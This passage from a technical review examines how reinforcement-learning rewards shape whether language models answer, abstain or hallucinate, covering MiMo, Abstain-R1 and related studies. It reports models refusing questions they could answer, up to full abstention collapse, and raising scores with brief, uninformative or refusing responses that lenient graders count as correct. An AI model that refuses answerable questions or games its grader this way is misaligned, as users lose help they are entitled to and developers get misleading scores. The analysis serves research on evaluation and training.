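| TriviaQA: wrong | 61.5 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| TriviaQA: neither | 2.0 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| SimpleQA: right | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 51.1 | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| SimpleQA: neither | 47.0 | 85.7 | 83.6 |

Without the reasoning reward, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell by about 35 percentage points. About 28 of those points went to "neither" and 7 to right answers. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell by almost 39 points, but accuracy didn't change.

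MiMo had a hallucination rate of 12.4% on SimpleQA and answered 1.9% of the questions correctly. It attempted about 14% of the questions, and 87% of those answers were wrong. OpenAI reported a higher hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini, 26%, but that model answered 22% of the questions correctly.

MiMo didn't withhold answers at random, though. On SimpleQA, it went from answering 53% of the questions to answering 14%. Random withholding would therefore have reduced its share of right answers from 1.9% to about 0.5%, and on TriviaQA from 36.5% to about 26%. Either MiMo mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong, or it learned enough new answers to make up for the right ones it withheld. We can't tell which from the final totals.

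Rewarding the reasoning made MiMo answer slightly more often. On TriviaQA, the share of questions it answered rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share it answered correctly rose by 2.6. On SimpleQA, those shares rose by 2.1 points and only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues judged that the extra computation brought diminishing returns. Each setup was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

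The "neither" row may include responses that the grader couldn't read, such as reasoning that never reached a final answer. Before training, this matters little on TriviaQA, where the whole row is 2%, but it could matter more on SimpleQA, where the row is 47%. The format penalty discourages unreadable responses, so some may have disappeared during training as refusals increased. If 10 of the 47 points were unreadable responses and training eliminated them all, abstentions rose by nearly 49 points instead of 39. Unreadable responses are worth logging as a fourth share.

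An accuracy curve can also mislead if its denominator leaves out refusals. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced the accuracy gain that *KnowRL* reported, with accuracy on attempted questions rising from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, so right answers fell from about 1.8% of all questions to about 0.4%.

### Long answers became shorter

The same training made long answers more accurate partly because the models made fewer claims per response and refused some of the questions in FactScore, a test that checks each claim in biographies the models write. The scoring counted a refusal with no claims as correct.

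That rule can raise a model's score even when its claims are no more accurate. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies and, on average, 60% of the claims in each are right. It then learns to refuse 20 of the requests and still averages 60% on the other 80. If each refusal counts as fully correct, its average score rises from 60% to 68%.

The grading prompt that Wang and colleagues used for long answers has a similar gap. The grader classifies each sentence as supported by the reference text, unsupported, contradicted, or not in need of support, a category that includes disclaimers. The grader marks a response as fully grounded if every sentence is supported or needs no support, so a response that contains only a disclaimer passes. The grader also judges separately whether the response did what the user requested, so a developer can catch such responses.

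Wang and colleagues noticed that the model was avoiding errors with brief or uninformative responses and tried two remedies:

- **A comparison with the starting model.** A judge compared the two models' responses, and the trained model earned 1 if its response was the more informative. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the starting model's longer responses contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the shorter ones anyway.
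- **A count of claims.** The model earned a score between 0 and 1 for the number of claims it made relative to the starting model. It wrote more, especially late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks, FactScore among them.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports a faster version of the same change. In early runs with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only factuality made responses much shorter within a few steps. The paper's training curves for a Qwen model also show how well responses cover the points each prompt calls for. With the factuality reward alone, factual grounding improved faster than under any other reward tested, but coverage stayed at or below its starting level. Rewarding only coverage raised coverage but made grounding collapse.

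### How far the MiMo curve generalises

The curve shows one model, MiMo, on one dataset, TriviaQA, and MiMo may have improved there partly because it trained on similar questions. On SimpleQA, the run without the reasoning reward ended with the same accuracy it started with. The early fall in errors seems to transfer better than the later gain in right answers.

MiMo isn't the only model whose accuracy rises slowly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced sustained accuracy gains in OLMo, Llama and Qwen models on unseen NaturalQuestions items. This is evidence that accuracy can rise, but it doesn't show whether abstention rises first.

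MiMo's refusals also depended on the prompt. It stopped refusing unanswerable questions when the test prompts no longer told it to say "I don't know". Wang and colleagues recommend putting that instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A hallucination curve measured with the instruction may therefore be a poor guide to how a product without it will behave. Testing each checkpoint with and without the instruction would reveal the difference early.

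The grader is another source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. It tends to hallucinate, but they found it stricter than Gemini-Flash at checking responses against a reference. Early experiments with Gemini-Flash as the grader gave worse results.

After training, some scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose and others fell. These mixed results only weakly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that learning to refuse unanswerable questions doesn't harm other abilities. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so if a model attempts the set once, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

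### Abstain-R1: both curves rose together

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report a run with a different pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to abstain on unanswerable questions and to explain what was missing. For example, a question might ask for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. A good response would say "I don't know" and ask for the value of $y$.

Training had two stages. The model first learned by imitation from about 4,600 worked examples by DeepSeek-V3, roughly half of them unanswerable, in subjects from mathematics to medicine. It then went through 100 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Every response in the right format earned 1 point, plus the following:

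| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

During the GRPO stage, abstention on unanswerable questions, explanation quality and accuracy on answerable questions rose together, but accuracy rose much less than the other two.

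Liang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed and tested them on Abstain-Test, their own benchmark of about 2,900 questions. For answerable questions, the wrong share below is 100% minus the right and withheld shares.

| Training | Answerable: right (%) | Answerable: withheld (%) | Answerable: wrong (%) | Unanswerable: withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 32.4 | 9.4 |
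| Imitation only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 51.9 |
| GRPO only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 65.1 |
| Both stages | 57.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 68.1 |
| Both stages, no penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 17.7 | 82.4 |
| No unanswerable training data | 67.5 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 4.4 |

Adding GRPO after imitation reduced wrong answers to answerable questions by 4.9 points. Abstentions on these questions rose by 3.1 points and right answers by 1.8, so withholding accounted for most of the fall in errors.

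Accuracy rose under the full method, but it would have risen further if the model hadn't been learning to abstain. The version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than the full version. It answered nearly all of them, but its risk was higher, at about 32% compared with 28% for the full version.

### Why the two runs differ

The curves differ partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues plotted right and wrong answers to one set of answerable questions. Each time MiMo withheld an answer, it lost the chance to get that question right, so withholding more answers limited its accuracy. Liang and colleagues plotted abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones. Each percentage is calculated on a separate set of questions, so a model can improve on both at once by learning to tell the two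 sets apart. They did not plot abstention on answerable questions, which would have shown when the unwanted refusals appeared.

The two rewards also rank abstention differently. Suppose a group of five responses to an answerable question contains four wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under Wang and colleagues' reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. Under Liang and colleagues' reward, the signs are reversed, because it penalizes refusing an answerable question more than answering it incorrectly. Their reward therefore encouraged guessing on every answerable question, even those the model couldn't reliably answer.

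The penalty determined whether accuracy rose or fell while the model was learning to abstain. The best evidence is the experiment without the penalty, which used the same data and the same imitation stage. Accuracy fell from 55.4% before GRPO to 46.1%, and abstentions on answerable questions rose from 17.3% to 36.2%. With a penalty half as large, accuracy was still 57.1%.

Liang and colleagues' reward only works if the developer knows which training questions have answers. It teaches a model to recognise whether a question is well posed, which is a different skill from the one MiMo needed. A question about Kalai's birthday is well posed, so under this reward a model that hasn't learned the date should still guess.

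The subject of the questions also matters. Liang and colleagues break down their results by subject, comparing the original model with the final one.

| Share (%) | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | World knowledge, before | World knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 46.6 | 71.2 | 42.5 | 37.0 |
| Answerable: withheld | 4.5 | 0.4 | 21.5 | 39.0 |
| Answerable: wrong | 48.9 | 28.4 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
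| Unanswerable: withheld | 6.4 | 68.6 | 20.5 | 58.5 |

In mathematics, the model gave many more right answers and almost stopped refusing questions it should answer. On world knowledge, wrong answers fell by 12 points, but right answers fell too, so the whole improvement came from withholding answers. That is far closer to MiMo's result on SimpleQA than to the joint rise. The same happened on a multiple-choice version of PopQA, where accuracy stayed at about 77% and abstentions on answerable questions rose from 8.6% to 12.0%.

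This fits the training data. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, and the GRPO stage rewarded it for doing so. That stage included no factual questions, so nothing penalised the model for refusing one it could answer.

Both teams got unanswerable mathematics problems from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Shi, Zhao and Song had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for instance by deleting a necessary number or adding contradictory conditions. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the changes were correct. The remaining problems may still be answerable, in which case training rewards the model for refusing a problem it could solve.

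Shi and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO to train four models on mixtures of ordinary problems and problems altered to be unanswerable. When at least 10% of the problems were altered, refusals by the two instruction-tuned models often leveled off within the first 50 steps, close to MiMo's 40. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning took 100 to 150 steps, and the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to refuse unless at least 30% of the problems were altered. Models can therefore learn to refuse quickly, but the speed depends on the model and the data.

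Accuracy on answerable problems often fell. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got about 25% of the answerable test problems right when half of the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 36% when none were. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got between 50% and 53% right at every mixture. The reward was 0 both for a wrong answer and for refusing an answerable problem, so it lacked the penalty that protected accuracy in Abstain-R1.

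After training with 10% altered problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of the questions in SelfAware, a factual test, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues take such results as a sign that their models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. All their answerable tests were in mathematics. They would need answerable factual questions in the same test to show that the skill transfers.

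The last difference is the starting point. When GRPO began, Liang and colleagues' model was already withholding answers to 51.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. Most of the change had happened during imitation, before their GRPO curves begin. If abstention did rise before accuracy, it may have done so in that earlier stage.

*Mem-π* (2026) shows that the starting abstention rate can affect the speed of learning, though in a different setting, where a module learns whether to offer an agent advice from memory or to abstain. When the module started with about a 50% chance of abstaining, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps. When it started with a chance near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached that of the first module.

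A model that rarely abstains before training can still learn to, however. MiMo withheld at most 2% of its answers on TriviaQA before training and learned to abstain within tens of steps. The GRPO-only version of Abstain-R1, which had no examples to imitate, went from 9.4% to 65.1% abstention on unanswerable questions, close to the 68.1% of the full version, which did have examples. But the GRPO-only version abstained and correctly explained what was missing on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full version.

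## Test whether rising accuracy means new facts, better recall or better reasoning

MiMo's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues say that during the slow part of training, the model acquires new knowledge or refines its reasoning. Their curves fit either explanation equally well, and they fit other explanations just as well.

Training can raise accuracy through elicitation, which makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce sometimes. It can also do so through acquisition, which adds a fact that the model did not have. Four causes are worth testing for:

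| Cause of the gain | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| An answer the model gave sometimes becomes its usual one | Sample the starting model many times on each question | It gets most of the newly right questions right at least once |
| Reasoning before answering recalls more | Switch reasoning off for both checkpoints | Most of the gain disappears |
| The model memorised facts in the training questions | Drop test questions about facts that occur in training | The gain shrinks |
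| The model attempts more questions | Make both checkpoints answer everything | The gain shrinks |

Several causes can operate in one run, so a developer needs all four tests.

### A reward reinforces only what the model samples

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 25% of samples. A GRPO group of eight responses will contain at least one right answer with probability $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%. The right answer gets a positive advantage in nearly all of those groups, so training can make it the model's usual answer without adding a fact. If the model is right in only 0.1% of samples, the probability falls to $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. With a binary reward, the other 99% or so of groups would provide no training signal on that question.

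| Chance of a right answer per sample | At least one right in a group of 8 | At least one right in 20 such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 34% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 15% |

The last column shows roughly what happens when a run goes through its training questions 20 times. It assumes the success rate stays the same until the first right answer, but training on other questions may raise or lower that rate.

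### Compare one answer after training with many before it

Researchers measure what a model can produce with pass@k, the share of questions it gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance of a right answer to question $i$, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different pass@k. One might have a 25% chance of answering each question correctly, while another might always answer the same quarter of the questions correctly and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but with eight attempts per question the first reaches 90% and the second stays at 25%. Elicitation could therefore greatly improve the first model's accuracy but not the second's.

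To apply this test, a developer compares the starting model's pass@k with the trained model's accuracy when it answers each question once. Comparing question by question is best, since the totals could match even if the two models succeed on different questions.

In the best-known use of the test, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts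 (pass@256). Training made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve, but it stopped solving others altogether.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the starting model had reached its correct answers by lucky guessing. Of the hardest GSM8K problems (school-level mathematics) it had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, raised the curve well above the starting model's. So the smaller model had room to improve, but reward alone did not produce that improvement.

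Researchers disagree about whether this is a limit of reinforcement learning or of current training recipes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit in its title, at least for training that follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger runs could overtake the starting model. When they sampled 32 responses per problem instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large $k$.

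The test is harder to interpret for factual questions, because a short answer shows no reasoning to check and at least one of hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. A high pass@256 on questions with few plausible answers is therefore weak evidence that the model had the facts.

### On factual questions, most of the gain is elicitation

*Beyond Reasoning* best isolates factual recall. The researchers told three models to answer directly, without reasoning, and trained them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training, even if the wording differed. These choices rule out reasoning in the response and memorised training facts as causes of higher accuracy.

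| NaturalQuestions accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

The test facts did not occur in training, so the models must have already stored them or guessed them. The pass@k curves support this. With one or two attempts, the trained models did about as well as the starting models with 16 or 32, and the gap between trained and starting models closed by 256 attempts. Taking the most common of 32 answers from a starting model helped only slightly, so the right answer was often among the 32 but not the most common.

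The researchers also sampled each starting model 128 times on every test question it had got wrong, and counted how many of those errors training corrected.

| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Errors corrected by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The corrections in the top row may not reflect new knowledge, because a question with no right answers in 128 samples can still have a success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Some of these corrections may be guesses too.

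The hardest questions, those with no right answers in 128 samples, made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. The researchers found that right answers to some of these questions did appear during training, and the reward then made them more likely. This fits the arithmetic above: at a 1% success rate, 28% of questions would show no right answer in 128 samples, but most would produce a rewarded answer within 20 groups of eight samples. Developers are right to remove questions the model never answers correctly from fine-tuning data, where new facts can damage old ones, but they may want to keep those questions for reinforcement learning with a binary reward.

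On SimpleQA, however, where the starting models got only about 4–5% right, none of the training methods, including reinforcement learning, brought a meaningful gain. The researchers attribute this to how rarely the models produced a right answer there.

Part of an accuracy gain can also come from wording. *Beyond Reasoning* used a language model as the grader because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. On 200 responses, the grader's agreement with human judges rose from 89% before training to 95% after, and it accepted no answer that the humans rejected. Wang and colleagues rewarded MiMo for short answers that exactly matched the reference, so MiMo could have gained some accuracy on TriviaQA just by learning to word its answers like TriviaQA's reference answers.

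### A model can store an answer it never gives

Failing the many-samples test doesn't prove that a fact is missing. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that models hold internally but do not express. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored each answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's word probabilities. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether an answer is right.

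The paper measures knowledge as the share of right-and-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of about 76%. In the paper's illustration, two right and four wrong candidates form eight pairs. The model's answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

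On average across the three models, the probe measured about 40% more knowledge than the best score based on word probabilities, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to these samples by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it.

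Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers would raise accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answers missing from the samples would raise it to 32.0%, but that further gain isn't possible in practice, because the model has to produce an answer before a probe can select it or a reward can reinforce it.

Ranking is easier than recall. A person who picks the right name from a list may not be able to supply it unaided, and whether to call that knowledge is partly a matter of definition. Still, if a model gives no right answers to a question in 1,000 samples before training and reliably answers it afterward, training may have elicited a fact the model already had. Pass@k alone can't show that training added the fact.

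### Reasoning can help a model recall a fact

Reasoning can help a model answer simple factual questions, such as when someone was born, even though there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning and not from extra stored facts. Reasoning raised pass@k on both SimpleQA Verified and a set of simple questions about entities, up to the 100 attempts they tested, and nearly doubled the score in some cases.

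One of the two mechanisms they found is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On the entity questions it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain came partly from the length, not only from having reasoning turned on. Adding more filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

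The other mechanism is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. However, the model may invent the related facts, and its final answer was more likely to be false when its reasoning contained false statements.

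These results don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues. They come from switching reasoning on and off in a finished model, whereas Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Reasoning can let a model reach more facts even if the reinforcement learning that trained the reasoning added none.

More varied answers can also raise pass@k without any improvement in recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes this from two other effects of reasoning: inferring an answer from related facts and recalling a stored one. More variety raises the chance of at least one correct answer but doesn't make the model consistently right. Better recall can also make it consistently right, but only on facts it has stored, which the researchers identify with separate tests. They argue that recall is the main effect of reasoning.

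Reasoning learned on mathematics may not be the best kind for recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average when the prompt forced them to leave their reasoning empty. Adding "think step-by-step" improved recall by 0.8% over their usual reasoning, which suggests that their usual reasoning could be better. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a reward for right answers.

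*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that this training improved recall on other benchmarks, but notes that the design doesn't separate better access to stored facts from exposure to facts during training. Its own experiment trained a model on rare facts and tested it on common facts of a different type. After training, the model produced common facts that it had previously failed to produce, which suggests better access to stored facts.

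For a run like MiMo's, where the model reasons both before and after training, a developer should also test both checkpoints with reasoning off. If accuracy still rises, the model has become better at direct recall. If it doesn't, training has changed the reasoning or made the model depend on it more.

### Extra attempts and overlapping questions

A model that used to abstain can gain accuracy by guessing. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions as well as Llama, with these results:

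| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 30.1 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| GRPO with a binary reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning added 7.1 points of accuracy. Answering more questions could explain this gain by itself if the untrained model would have been right on 22% of the questions it declined, which is plausible. The same explanation for GRPO's 14-point gain would require 43%. But the untrained model was right on only 34% of the questions it chose to answer, and it would be odd for it to do better on those it declined. Llama declined only 6.0% of questions before GRPO, so answering more of them can account for at most 6 of the 17.6 points it gained.

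The bound is even tighter for MiMo. At most 2% of its TriviaQA responses were abstentions before training, so new attempts could add no more than 2 points to its accuracy. After training it withheld up to 26.2% of its answers, so its accuracy might be higher than the reported 45.9% if it had to answer every question.

Overlap between training and test questions is a more serious possibility for MiMo, because part of its training data came from TriviaQA. A small overlap can account for a large share of a gain. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions cover facts that appear in training, and accuracy rises from 40% to 76% on those questions and from 40% to 41% on the other 800. Overall accuracy then rises by 8 points, 7.2 of which come from the overlap.

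*Beyond Reasoning* found such questions by searching for pairs with similar meanings and then having a language model judge whether both asked for the same fact. Matching the text alone would miss pairs such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Which novel did Jane Austen publish in 1815?".

### Can reward alone teach a new fact?

Training on scores alone can, in principle, teach a model a fact it did not know. Suppose a model guesses Kalai's birthday at random from 365 dates. It will need 365 guesses on average to hit the right one, or about 46 groups of eight. The correct response then gets an advantage of about +2.6, and further training could make it the model's usual answer. If the fact is a surname or a village, there may be millions of candidates, and a training run would almost certainly end before the first correct guess. Fine-tuning can supply the same fact in a single example.

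No study seems to have isolated facts that a model learned through reward alone. Tests on held-out facts, like those in *Beyond Reasoning*, can't detect them, because the model would learn such facts from the training questions. Researchers could test for this learning by inventing people, as Zucchet and colleagues did, so that the model couldn't have stored anything about them. They would train the model on questions about these people without showing it the answers, then ask the same questions in new words. Varying the number of possible answers would show how quickly learning slows as guessing gets harder.

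Until someone runs such an experiment, elicitation is the better default explanation for a gain under reinforcement learning. For MiMo, this explanation is plausible but untested, since overlap and wording could account for some of the 9.4 points.

### Training for reasoning can erode abstention

A reward that makes a model better at answering can also make it worse at declining. Shi and colleagues call this the hallucination tax. When they trained four models only on answerable mathematics problems, all four refused fewer unanswerable questions, even though the prompt still invited "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test before training and 8% after.

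Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones reversed the effect in three of the four models.

| Model | UMWP refused, ordinary training (%) | UMWP refused, 10% unanswerable (%) | MATH-500 right, ordinary training (%) | MATH-500 right, 10% unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 70 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 70 | 70 |
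| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 43 | 40 |

Accuracy on MATH-500, a general test of mathematics, hardly changed. But the three Qwen models' accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, although that test has only 40 problems.

Before training, the models refused at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average, so they had little refusal to lose. With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 85%. Shi and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal, but the model learned a new behaviour because the training now rewarded it.

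Reasoning training can also change how many facts a model gets right. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with versions that do not reason. They sorted the reasoning models by whether their developers had used supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, or both. These are some of their results:

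| Training for reasoning | Comparison | SimpleQA right (%) | TriviaQA right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
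| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B and its R1-distilled version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

They conclude that the full pipeline tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. But these figures measure accuracy, which can fall without more hallucination if a model abstains more or never reaches an answer. DeepMath-Zero, another model trained only with reinforcement learning, repeated the same flawed reasoning in 17.8% of its failed SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In one of the paper's examples, DeepMath-Zero looped without producing a valid answer, so it failed without making a false claim.

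The paper's calibration results bear more directly on abstention. Yao and colleagues sampled each model ten times per question and compared how often its most common answer recurred with how often that answer was right. The average mismatch rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 for DeepMath-Zero and fell from about 0.15 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. If agreement between samples stops tracking accuracy, a filter based on agreement will withhold more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

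*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) disagrees about the full pipeline, finding much more hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. Its comparisons include DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the question as unsettled.

The two findings may be compatible. The papers used different measures and tests, and a model that abstains less can become more accurate while hallucinating more.

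Neither paper isolates the effect of the training pipeline. The released models also differ in their data and length of training, and Yao and colleagues' result for Qwen3-32B compares one model with reasoning on and off. The subject of the training may matter as much as its stages. The models in the table were trained mostly on mathematics, code and logic, whereas in *Beyond Reasoning*, reinforcement learning on factual questions raised the factual accuracy of instruction-tuned models. A fair test would put the same starting model through each pipeline with the same data.

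A developer who plans factuality training for a reasoning model should therefore measure how often the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and withholds an answer, both before and after the reasoning stage. If that stage removed most of the model's refusals, some of the early rise in abstention during factuality training may only restore them.

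## Recognise when refusal takes over

A model can learn to abstain so quickly that it stops answering questions it could get right. Sometimes accuracy drops by only a few points. At worst, the run ends in abstention collapse, where the model refuses nearly everything, and its average reward may keep rising as this happens.

Refusals spread quickly because one short response fits every question. In a training step with 256 questions and a group of eight responses to each, a model that says "I don't know" 2% of the time produces about 41 refusals. Each refusal that scores above its group's average reinforces the same few words. If the model answers a particular question correctly 2% of the time, a group of eight responses has only about a one in seven chance of including a correct answer, and reinforcing that answer helps mainly with that question.

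Response length can widen the gap because the original GRPO formula averages each response's update over its tokens. Each token in a four-token refusal therefore gets 100 times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer with the same advantage. The difference is smaller if the model reasons at length before refusing, and some variants of GRPO avoid it by averaging over all the tokens in a batch.

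### A tiny reward for abstaining can act like a large one

If a right answer earns a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions has an average reward of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each abstention is 0.75 above the average, so its advantage is $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$.

With the rewards from the MiMo run (1, 0.1 and 0), the average is 0.025, each abstention is 0.075 above it, and the standard deviation is 0.0433. The advantage is again +1.73 because the differences and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large as before, so their ratio is unchanged. An abstention reward of 0.01 would have nearly the same effect.

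One right answer changes the picture. These are the advantages for both groups:

| Group of eight | Rewards (right, withheld, wrong) | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 withheld | 1, 0, −1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 wrong, 2 withheld | 1, 0.1, 0 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 withheld | 1, 0, −1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 withheld | 1, 0.1, 0 | +2.62 | −0.15 | −0.46 |

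In the second group, the first set of rewards still makes abstaining more likely, while the second makes it slightly less likely. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition, which in this report's terms is that abstentions get a negative advantage when the share of attempted answers that are right exceeds the answering threshold. With the MiMo rewards, that threshold is 10%. A group of eight that includes an abstention has at most seven attempts, so one right answer is always enough to make the update discourage abstaining. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, right answers have to outnumber wrong ones to have that effect.

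This could help explain why the curves differ. MiMo would learn to abstain at full speed on questions it never got right, and would start to unlearn this on any question as soon as it gave a right answer. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose after the early fall in errors, whereas accuracy fell slightly in the TruthRL runs without documents, which used rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The models and training questions also differed, so the rewards may not be the main reason.

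The calculation also depends on the variant of GRPO. Pan and colleagues divide by the standard deviation for both TIAR and their rerun of TruthRL, and Zeng and colleagues do the same in their comparison runs. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, loosened the upper clipping limit and added dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose responses all earned the same reward with new samples. None of these changes removes the division, but their description of the algorithm gives no formula for the advantage. If they only subtracted the average, the advantage of abstaining in the first group would be 0.075 with their rewards and 0.75 with TruthRL's.

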